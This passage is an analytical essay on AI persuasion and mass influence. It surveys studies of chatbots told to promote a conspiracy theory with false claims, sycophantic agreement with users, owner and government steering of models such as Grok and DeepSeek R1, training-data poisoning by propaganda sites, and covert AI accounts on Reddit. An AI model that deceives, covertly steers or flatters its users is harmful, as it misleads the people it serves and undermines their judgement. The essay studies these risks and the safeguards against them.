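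This seems to conflict with the *Science* study of political persuasion, in which instructing a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The topics may explain the difference. Both sides of an argument about taxes can find plenty of real facts, so they gain little by inventing some, but someone defending a false theory will run out of them sooner.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one of the four newer models, behaved as if it already had a truth constraint. When instructed to promote the theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in most of the others and openly refused in the rest, so belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.0 points.

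| Model | Attempted to promote the theory | Supporting claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't do this, but in early 2026 most developers hadn't. Of the three models in the table that complied with the request, the most persuasive made the fewest false statements, which should worry anyone relying on fact-checkers.

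### True facts and false conclusions

People are usually misled by which facts a speaker selects, and requiring each statement to be true doesn't prevent this. Someone arguing that NASA faked the moon landings could truthfully say that the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, that the flag looks as if it is waving, and that NASA later erased its original tapes of the first landing, while leaving out the moon rocks that scientists around the world have studied.

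A simple calculation shows how much selection can do. Suppose there are 20 independent pieces of evidence about a theory. Five of them are each twice as likely if the theory is true, and the other 15 are each twice as likely if it is false. Someone who starts with even odds and hears all 20 should end up with odds of

$$\frac{2^{5}}{2^{15}}=\frac{1}{1024}$$

or about a thousand to one against the theory. Someone who hears only the first five, and doesn't suspect that there are others, will end up with odds of $2^5$, or 32 to 1 in favour. Everything they heard was true.

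Costello and colleagues found signs of this in their data. Belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points even in the most accurate quarter of the ordinary GPT-4o's conversations, and by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter with the truth constraint. A better instruction would require the model to include the most important evidence against its conclusion, but then the model would not be much of an advocate. Somebody would also have to judge which evidence was most important, and importance is harder to check than a date or a statistic.

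The constraint also depends on whether the model can distinguish true claims from false ones. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports on a study that asked ChatGPT whether more than 700 scientific claims were true. It was right about 80% of the time, which is 60% of the way from random guessing to a perfect score, and it sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Such a model will do well on claims about the moon landings, where the evidence is overwhelming, and much worse on very recent findings.

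### Chatbots that nobody has told to persuade

For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors false stories online, to write 30 questions based on false claims from China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots tested rejected that premise, and on average they debunked the false claims about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

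AI can also warn people about a false story before it reaches them. WashU (2026) describes an experiment with 4,293 registered American voters, some of whom read a short AI-written article that warned them about an election rumour and explained what was wrong with it. All of them then read an article arguing for the rumour. Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among people who hadn't read the warning and fell slightly among those who had. The total effect was a modest 0.55 points, and it was smaller a week later. But once experts had refined the instructions, a model could write such articles as fast as the rumours appeared, and further human review didn't make them more effective.

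Costello and colleagues cite earlier research that used similar conversations to address doubts about vaccines and climate change. One trial tested a chatbot for parents of girls in middle school, aiming to increase vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. A trial like this can count vaccinations, which are a better measure of benefit than a rating on a screen. The conversations in the 2024 conspiracy study also lowered belief in theories about the COVID-19 pandemic by 11.8 points.

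### AI as a mediator

An AI can also help people who disagree without taking a side. The best-known example is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that political decisions get their legitimacy from free discussion. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion. The system drafts a statement that it predicts the whole group will accept, the members criticise the draft, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and members of a group tended to agree more afterwards. However, a group can still agree on a false claim.

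*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses human deliberation as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people's opinions. The standard comes from deliberative polls, in which organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. The organisers then poll them again. These polls aim to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. If a chatbot moves opinions in the same direction as deliberation does, that is some evidence that its influence is benign, and people don't have to agree beforehand on which opinions are right to use this test.

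In one study, 4,088 Americans discussed policies with one of six models told to act as a discussion partner and not to argue for anything. Even so, about 44% of people said the conversation had changed their views. Across 65 proposals, on subjects such as taxes, energy and chatbots, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls. The control group, which talked to a chatbot about travel, showed no such pattern.

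But the conversations didn't bring political opponents together. In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points, while after the AI conversations it was practically unchanged. The researchers suggest this may be because chatbots too readily tell people what they want to hear, though they haven't tested this. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites Cass Sunstein's finding that people who deliberate only with others who already agree with them become more extreme, and talking to a chatbot that flatters its user could have the same effect.

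Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a shift in the same direction also doesn't prove that people changed their minds for equally good reasons. They advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

### The case for persuading a public for its own good

If AI can talk people out of harmful falsehoods, we might think that governments or companies should use it to do so on a large scale. The argument needs five premises:

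1. Some widespread false beliefs do serious harm.
2. Conversations with AI can weaken these beliefs.
3. They can do so by fair means.
4. Somebody can be trusted to decide which beliefs to target.
5. The benefits outweigh the risks to people's independence and the risk of misuse.

The first premise is easy to defend. In 2020, the false theory that 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks, according to New Atlas. The experiments support the second premise for people who agree to talk, but getting believers to start a conversation may be harder than persuading them during one.

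The third premise is true of some systems. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the 2024 chatbot's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, and the participants knew they were talking to a machine. The premise would not be true of an assistant that secretly steered its users, even towards something good for them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask an AI for everyday advice, and in some groups gave the AI a hidden aim, either harmful or benevolent. They point out that steering someone away from a choice they have thought through can benefit society and still be paternalistic towards them. Their results suggest that such influence is hard to police, because automated tools for spotting manipulative tactics didn't predict how far people's beliefs moved.

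### Who decides what is true or good?

The fourth premise is much weaker. The theories that people named in the 2026 experiments included the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which some scientists and intelligence agencies consider plausible. Letting researchers decide that this theory is false seems riskier than letting them decide that the Earth isn't flat. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that not all conspiracy theories are false. A campaign in 2020 to talk the public out of the laboratory theory would have used the best evidence its organisers had and might still have been wrong. The Conversation also asks what a tool that dislodges stubborn false beliefs would do to true ones.

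Judging whether a conclusion is good is harder than judging whether it is true, because facts alone cannot settle how much a country should tax the rich or whether it should allow assisted dying. Deliberative polls offer a partial answer, since they leave the conclusion to a random sample of citizens. But somebody still has to write the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can do this from a completely neutral position. They add that the approach comes from Western liberal democracies and may not suit societies with other traditions.

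It would help to limit any campaign to factual claims on which the evidence is public and clearly favors one side, and to publish the model's instructions. The argument would then justify telling people that vaccines don't cause autism, but not telling them how to vote.

### Independent judgement

A person who gives up a false belief because a machine told them to may be no better at thinking than before. If millions of people get into the habit of deferring to AI, they will accept its mistakes as readily as its corrections. In the 2026 experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Consulting several chatbots might not protect them, because the six models in DeliberationBench had nearly the same influence on opinion. If the models share a mistake, a second chatbot will appear to confirm it.

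On the other hand, these chatbots give reasons, and someone who changes their mind for good reasons is using their judgement. Frequent AI users in the 2026 experiments were harder to persuade, which is the opposite of what we would expect if using AI made people gullible, although sceptical people may simply use it differently. The chatbot's design probably matters a great deal. People get more practice at reasoning from a chatbot that asks them to examine their own evidence and says where its information is incomplete than from one that mostly trains them to agree by delivering twenty facts a minute.

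### When the tool changes hands

If a trustworthy government builds a persuasive system and uses it only to correct dangerous falsehoods, the next elected government could inherit both the system and the public's trust in it. The new government would have to change very little to spread falsehoods instead. In experiments, GPT-4o raised and lowered belief by about the same amount, with only its instructions changed. The AI that raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did could presumably have raised money for a worse cause too.

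People might not notice the change either, since they thought the AI was just as unbiased when it was misleading them. This is the most serious objection to the fifth premise, because it applies even if the first owner does everything right. A model that refuses to deceive, as GPT-5.2 mostly did, reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the new owner could replace the model or have it mislead people with true facts.

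### The cost of not persuading

Leaving the public alone also has risks, though people who make these objections sometimes write as if it had none. If a chatbot could talk someone out of the 5G theory but its owner decides not to offer it, that person may go on to burn down a phone mast. Governments that spread falsehoods won't stop just because more scrupulous governments refuse to answer them.

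A chatbot can't always stay neutral. If someone asks one why Ukraine bombed the monastery, it has to correct the false premise, decline to answer or go along with a lie. The models in DeliberationBench changed people's views even though persuasion wasn't the goal. AI companies can't avoid influencing their users, so they may as well try to do it accurately.

This reply works best when people come with a question. If a parent asks whether a vaccine is safe, an accurate answer that includes the real risks respects their judgement more than silence would. The reply is a weaker defence of campaigns that seek out people who never asked, and it doesn't defend secret campaigns at all, because they could have offered the same facts openly. The harm of a false belief also doesn't show that an AI campaign is the best way to correct it. A doctor the parent already knows might be as effective, without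 the risk that someone reprograms the AI after an election.

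## From single conversations to whole populations

So far, each experiment has measured what happens when one person talks to one chatbot, usually for a few minutes. To get from there to the indoctrination of a whole population, we need an argument with at least five premises:

1. Many people rely on a few AI systems.
2. Someone can steer what those systems say.
3. The effects last and accumulate.
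4. Rival voices don't cancel them.
5. People don't notice the influence, or don't resist it.

Strictly, these premises support only a conclusion about mass persuasion, since people can change their minds and remain open to contrary evidence. But it would still be worrying if a population only ever heard one side.

### Who relies on AI

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts contributed to, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users, up from 200 million a year earlier, so a few systems reach a very large audience. Over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

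Many of these people use AI to write code or emails, which gives it little chance to influence their politics. The premise becomes more plausible as assistants replace search engines. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, point out that people using a search engine read one or several pages, while people asking an assistant get a single answer compiled from such pages. If people stop visiting the original pages, publishers may lose the income they need to keep writing them, which would leave fewer competing sources.

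However, people using the same system can hear different messages. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. The scripted users differed only in their politics, which they revealed in small talk. They then asked about a topic and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT tended to agree with whoever was asking, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and xAI's Grok agreed only with conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user the same answer.

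A chatbot that agrees with everybody may make people more certain of what they already think, but it won't persuade a whole country of one doctrine. Developers have a commercial reason to build one, because the people who rate a model's answers during training tend to prefer agreeable ones. An owner who wanted to change the public's mind would have to make the chatbot less agreeable, and might lose users to a more flattering rival.

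### What an owner can change

The best-documented case of an owner steering a chatbot is Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI offers on his social network, X. xAI made most of the changes through the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company puts before every conversation. The New York Times asked Grok the same 41 political questions under the successive prompts xAI used in 2025, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. With the prompt from mid-May, Grok wouldn't say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Musk promised to fix an answer that had called right-wing violence deadlier. By 6 July, xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and Grok then associated the left with more violent incidents.

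When another user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). After Musk objected, Grok answered the same question with low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. The version that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the 41 questions, which is good evidence that the instructions caused the slant.

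xAI's instructions to Grok didn't give the company precise control over its answers. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a newspaper report that by 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Earlier that month, Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction to be politically incorrect.

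Someone other than the owner can also steer a model. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa for a few hours in May 2025. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and The Decoder attributes it to a single employee.

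People noticed these changes because they were clumsy and because Grok posts many of its answers in public. A more recent change was much harder to see. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer model still accommodated conservative users on abortion but no longer accommodated liberal ones. Its average position did not change, so an audit of the average alone would have missed this.

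xAI's model also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026), so any slant in it can reach people who never use Musk's products. In one of the paper's examples, both Grokipedia and Wikipedia report that the governor of Ohio signed an abortion ban, but only Grokipedia introduces him as a "longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text was almost certain that Grokipedia's sentence supported conservatives and that Wikipedia's didn't. This makes the difference sound bigger than it is, because the program's score measures how sure it is that a sentence leans one way, not how far it leans. The description of the governor is also true.

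### What a government can change

China's government makes companies steer their models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require models to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a service to the public. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time and DeepSeek about 36%, while none of the five American models refused more than 2.8%. Some answers were badly wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

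The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so inferior technology doesn't explain it. Pan and Xu say they haven't proved that the rules caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the rules took effect, refused just 10% of the time, but that might be because it came out of academic research.

DeepSeek's R1 model steered users in two ways, by refusing to answer and by giving the official line. *R1dacted* (2025) quotes its answer to a question about Taiwan's independence movement, which stated that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times" and that reunification would surely come. When asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 responded with an apology and no answer. In both cases it skipped the reasoning it normally writes first. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's censorship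 persisted across languages and carried over to other models trained on its output. Someone outside China could therefore run one of those models on their own computer and still get censored answers.

The Taiwan answer is ordinary propaganda. The refusal persuades nobody directly, and it may alert people that the subject is sensitive, but it can also keep a population from seeing evidence and weighing it. A student who has never heard of the 1989 massacre, for example, won't learn about it from R1.

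Models from other countries also leave things out. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from the West, China and Russia about political figures. All showed some refusals or selective omissions, mostly tailored to each provider's home audience. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found that how favourably a model portrayed people depended on where its makers were based. These differences could come from deliberate choices or from the models' training text.

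A government can influence that text even in other countries' models, because AI developers collect much of their training data from the web. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of training data for Chinese state-coordinated media. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. They then gave an open American model extra training on 6,400 state-coordinated documents. When they asked both versions about Chinese politics in Chinese, the one with extra training gave the answer more favourable to the government nearly 80% of the time.

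That experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed the answers of commercial models. Human raters judged commercial models' answers more favourable in Chinese than in English in 75.3% of comparisons. But "more favourable" could mean a slightly warmer adjective, and nobody in these studies measured the effect on readers. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since reported on his website, solomonmg, that newer models complete phrases from state media more often than the models in the paper did.

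### Propaganda written for machines

A foreign government that neither owns nor regulates a popular chatbot can still publish material in the hope that models will pick it up. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network as a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a campaign group, counted over three million articles a year on the network's sites. The sites were so awkward to use that the group suspected they were meant mainly for machines, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

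NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. A study published the following month, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate in 416 answers that four chatbots gave to 13 questions based on Russian disinformation. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while saying that the claim was unverified or disputed. The paper also criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

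According to the paper, chatbots repeat propaganda mostly when they search the web about a subject that reliable sources haven't covered, which researchers call a data void. Later tests fit this explanation. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, and the models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. By contrast, chatbots mostly debunked the foreign falsehoods in NPR's test.

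The sources an AI assistant cites can also vary with language. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Citing a source doesn't mean agreeing with it, and the rates didn't rise before the vote, as they might have if someone had stepped up a campaign. But Latvia's Russian speakers got a different selection of sources from their Latvian-speaking neighbours.

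Planting propaganda in AI models is harder than some reports make it sound. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* says that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size. In the research behind this claim, the documents made models produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. Changing a model's answers about a war that thousands of newspapers cover is much harder.

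The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the European Union get at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate is rough because it combines a survey of news habits with data on what people search for. The EU has about 450 million people, so the minimum works out to one such answer a month for every 900 people. That is a problem worth fixing, but it is far too little contact to indoctrinate a population.

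### Accounts that hide the machine

A campaign can also use AI to run social media accounts that appear to belong to real people. The EU's diplomatic service found that 27% of the cases of foreign information manipulation it identified in 2025 involved AI, according to Centrum.cz. In an experiment with 8,221 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI-written propaganda raised agreement by 21.2 points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda written by people.

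Researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly tried this on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Over several months, their AI accounts posted more than a thousand comments under invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. The moderators told the forum's members in April 2025. The experiment is some evidence that people don't notice AI accounts, though it is unusually easy to persuade people on a forum where they ask for counterarguments.

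Bengio and colleagues found many attempts to manipulate people with AI outside experiments, but little systematic evidence that such manipulation is widespread or more effective than what people write themselves. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little sign that people had shared the content widely. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated.

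This is reassuring but not conclusive. The companies can investigate only what passes through their own systems, and the best-hidden accounts are the hardest to count. The report also came out in February 2026, before several of the models that have since done best in persuasion experiments were released.

### Why mass persuasion usually disappoints

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that results from single conversations will scale up. Political campaigns already spend huge sums on persuasion that mostly has very little effect. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Bengio and colleagues add that distributing a message often costs more than producing it, so cheaper writing removes only the smaller expense. In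 real life, people also hear competing views and have more to lose from a false belief than they do in a survey.

A simple sum shows how quickly an impressive effect can shrink. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a campaign gets 20% of a population to have one conversation with a chatbot, that the conversation moves each of them by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that 40% of the effect remains a month later. The average change across the population is

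$$0.20\times 10\times 0.40=0.8\text{ points}$$

If a rival campaign does the same in the opposite direction, the average change is zero. Without a rival, a 0.8-point change might decide a very close election if it translated into votes, but it wouldn't change a country's ideology.

We can use the same sum to see what would have to change for the result to become large:

| Invented scenario | Average change after a month (points) |
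|---|---|
| One conversation with 20% of people | 0.8 |
| The same, but the effect doesn't fade | 2.0 |
| One conversation with everyone | 4.0 |
| A conversation every month with everyone, for years | 6.7 |
| A conversation with everyone, and the effect doesn't fade | 10.0 |
| Any of these, with an equal rival | 0 |

The figure for monthly conversations comes from adding up what is left of each one:

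$$10\times(0.4+0.4^2+0.4^3+\dots)=10\times\frac{0.4}{1-0.4}\approx 6.7$$

The total stops growing because old effects fade as fast as new ones arrive. If the conversations took place every week and their effects faded at the same monthly rate, about 80% of the effect would survive from one conversation to the next, and the total would level off at around 39 points instead. Frequent contact could therefore turn a modest effect into a very large one, but only if later conversations worked as well as the first.

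Nobody seems to have tested whether repeated conversations keep changing people's views over months or years, and this is the weakest part of the case for mass indoctrination. People have probably heard the best arguments after a few conversations. In the quiz experiment, Claude's influence declined over just ten questions. But an assistant that someone consults every day can slant its account of each day's news instead of repeating one argument.

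The sceptics' point about cost also applies much better to campaigns that use covert accounts than to the owners of popular assistants. A covert campaign has to find an audience, but an assistant's owner already has one, and its users start the conversations. Giving another million people a slanted answer costs the owner no more than giving them a fair one.

### When rivals do and don't cancel out

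An equal rival reduces every scenario in the table to zero, so the argument depends above all on whether the persuader has serious competition. In the United States and Europe, people can choose between assistants that behave quite differently on contested subjects, as Timoneda's experiment shows. They also hear from newspapers, friends and political opponents.

But having several companies doesn't guarantee that their assistants are independent of one another. The same state media can end up in every company's training data, and one company's assistant may cite another company's encyclopedia. In the DeliberationBench study, six models had nearly the same influence on people's opinions.

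Two opposing campaigns can also divide a society while leaving its average opinion unchanged. If each reaches a different fifth of the population, then by our invented numbers one group moves up 4 points and the other moves down 4, leaving them 8 points further apart than before. People could divide themselves the same way, without anyone planning it, by picking assistants that agree with them.

The clearest example of how competition could fail is a country where the government controls the press and every AI assistant that is legal to use. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and its rules apply to every Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public. People there can still compare what they read with their own experience and with what friends tell them privately. The state controlled information long before chatbots existed, so it would be hard to tell how much difference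 AI makes. But of the cases described here, this one comes closest to meeting the first four premises.

### Do people notice?

People often don't notice when an AI assistant's suggestions are biased. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,506 people spent five minutes writing about social media with an AI that suggested text. The suggestions favored one side, and participants' own views moved by 13 points. Fewer than 30% detected the bias. Participants had no opposing argument to rebut, and they may have come to agree with the suggested words partly because they had accepted them as their own.

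Users also have no way to compare today's answer with the one they would have got last week. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces several versions of the prompt for xAI's "Ask Grok" feature from a single week, one of which included an instruction not to base answers on Musk's stated beliefs. Users can't see such edits and may mistake their effects for a natural feature of the model.

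People resist more when they do suspect a bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers told some participants that ChatGPT was politically biased, citing details such as its chief executive's donations to one party or the other. ChatGPT then tried over three rounds to persuade participants of what most academic economists believe, and the message about bias made it less persuasive. Suspecting bias helps people resist a slanted assistant, but it can also make them resist an accurate one. A politician who dislikes what chatbots say about the economy could make them less persuasive by calling them biased.

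### Safeguards

Each of the main safeguards attacks a different part of the argument:

| Safeguard | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| Warnings and AI literacy | People don't notice or resist |
| Disclosure and outside audits | Someone can steer the systems unseen |
| Competing systems | Rival voices don't cancel the effects |
| The EU's ban on manipulative techniques | Someone can steer what the systems say |
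| China's rules on human-like services | The effects last and accumulate |
| Developers' own policies | Someone can steer what the systems say |

Warnings have the best experimental support. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with Americans. Before talking to a chatbot that would try to change their views, some participants read a short paragraph warning that developers and users can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some also learned which side the chatbot would argue for.

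Overall, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference beyond the general warning. People who read a warning didn't trust AI significantly less afterwards, so they seem to have become wary of the conversation rather than of AI in general.

The 48.1% figure may overstate the warning's effect because it averages percentages, and a topic on which the chatbot barely moved anyone can show a large percentage drop from a very small change. People without a warning moved by 8.42 points on average, and the warning reduced this by an average of 2.06 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. Neither average is precise enough to show which figure is closer to the true effect. Participants also read the warning just before the conversation, whereas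 someone who uses an assistant every day would soon stop reading it. The experiments covered political opinions, and the researchers don't know whether a warning would also make people reject accurate corrections of false beliefs. Other researchers have yet to review the work.

Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had found limited evidence that AI literacy helps, and they report that labelling content as AI-generated hasn't reduced manipulation. The results are compatible because such labels disclose only that a machine wrote something, while Orchinik and Rand warned people that the machine might have a motive. A sensible label for a persuasive chatbot would therefore identify who is paying for it and what they want.

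Disclosure could also make steering harder to hide. If companies published every change to their system prompts, journalists could look for problems before a chatbot started praising Hitler. But a company can also train a slant into the model itself, where a published prompt won't reveal it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish information about their training data, which should help researchers look for state media in it. Audits of a model's answers can catch a slant whatever its source, but only if they test the situations in which it appears. OpenAI checks its models with about 500 prompts, each written in five political slants, and Anthropic uses pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions. Neither test varies the user or goes beyond a single exchange, according to Timoneda, so both could miss an assistant that treats liberals and conservatives differently after some small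 talk.

Competition needs some protection too, since the sum shows how much depends on it. Regulators could stop one company from becoming the default source of answers on every phone and browser, and public support for journalism would help fill the data voids that propagandists use. In a country where one assistant dominates, these measures would do more than a warning, but they can't make people consult a second source.

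Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that tricked people out of their savings would clearly meet these conditions. An assistant that moved its users' opinions on taxes by a few points with carefully chosen facts probably wouldn't, because a regulator would struggle to show that anyone had suffered significant harm.

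China's rules on chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional relationships with users took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, and prohibited emotional manipulation. Bengio and colleagues expect AI's influence to grow if people become more attached to it, so limits on emotional dependence could stop its effects from accumulating. But the rules restrain companies, not the state, which still requires chatbots to follow its political line.

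Developers disagree about how seriously to take persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the severe risks in its Preparedness Framework and said it would rely instead on investigating misuse and on rules for users, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations. Both policies deal mainly with outsiders who misuse a model. A company that slanted its own assistant would be responsible for enforcing its policy against itself.
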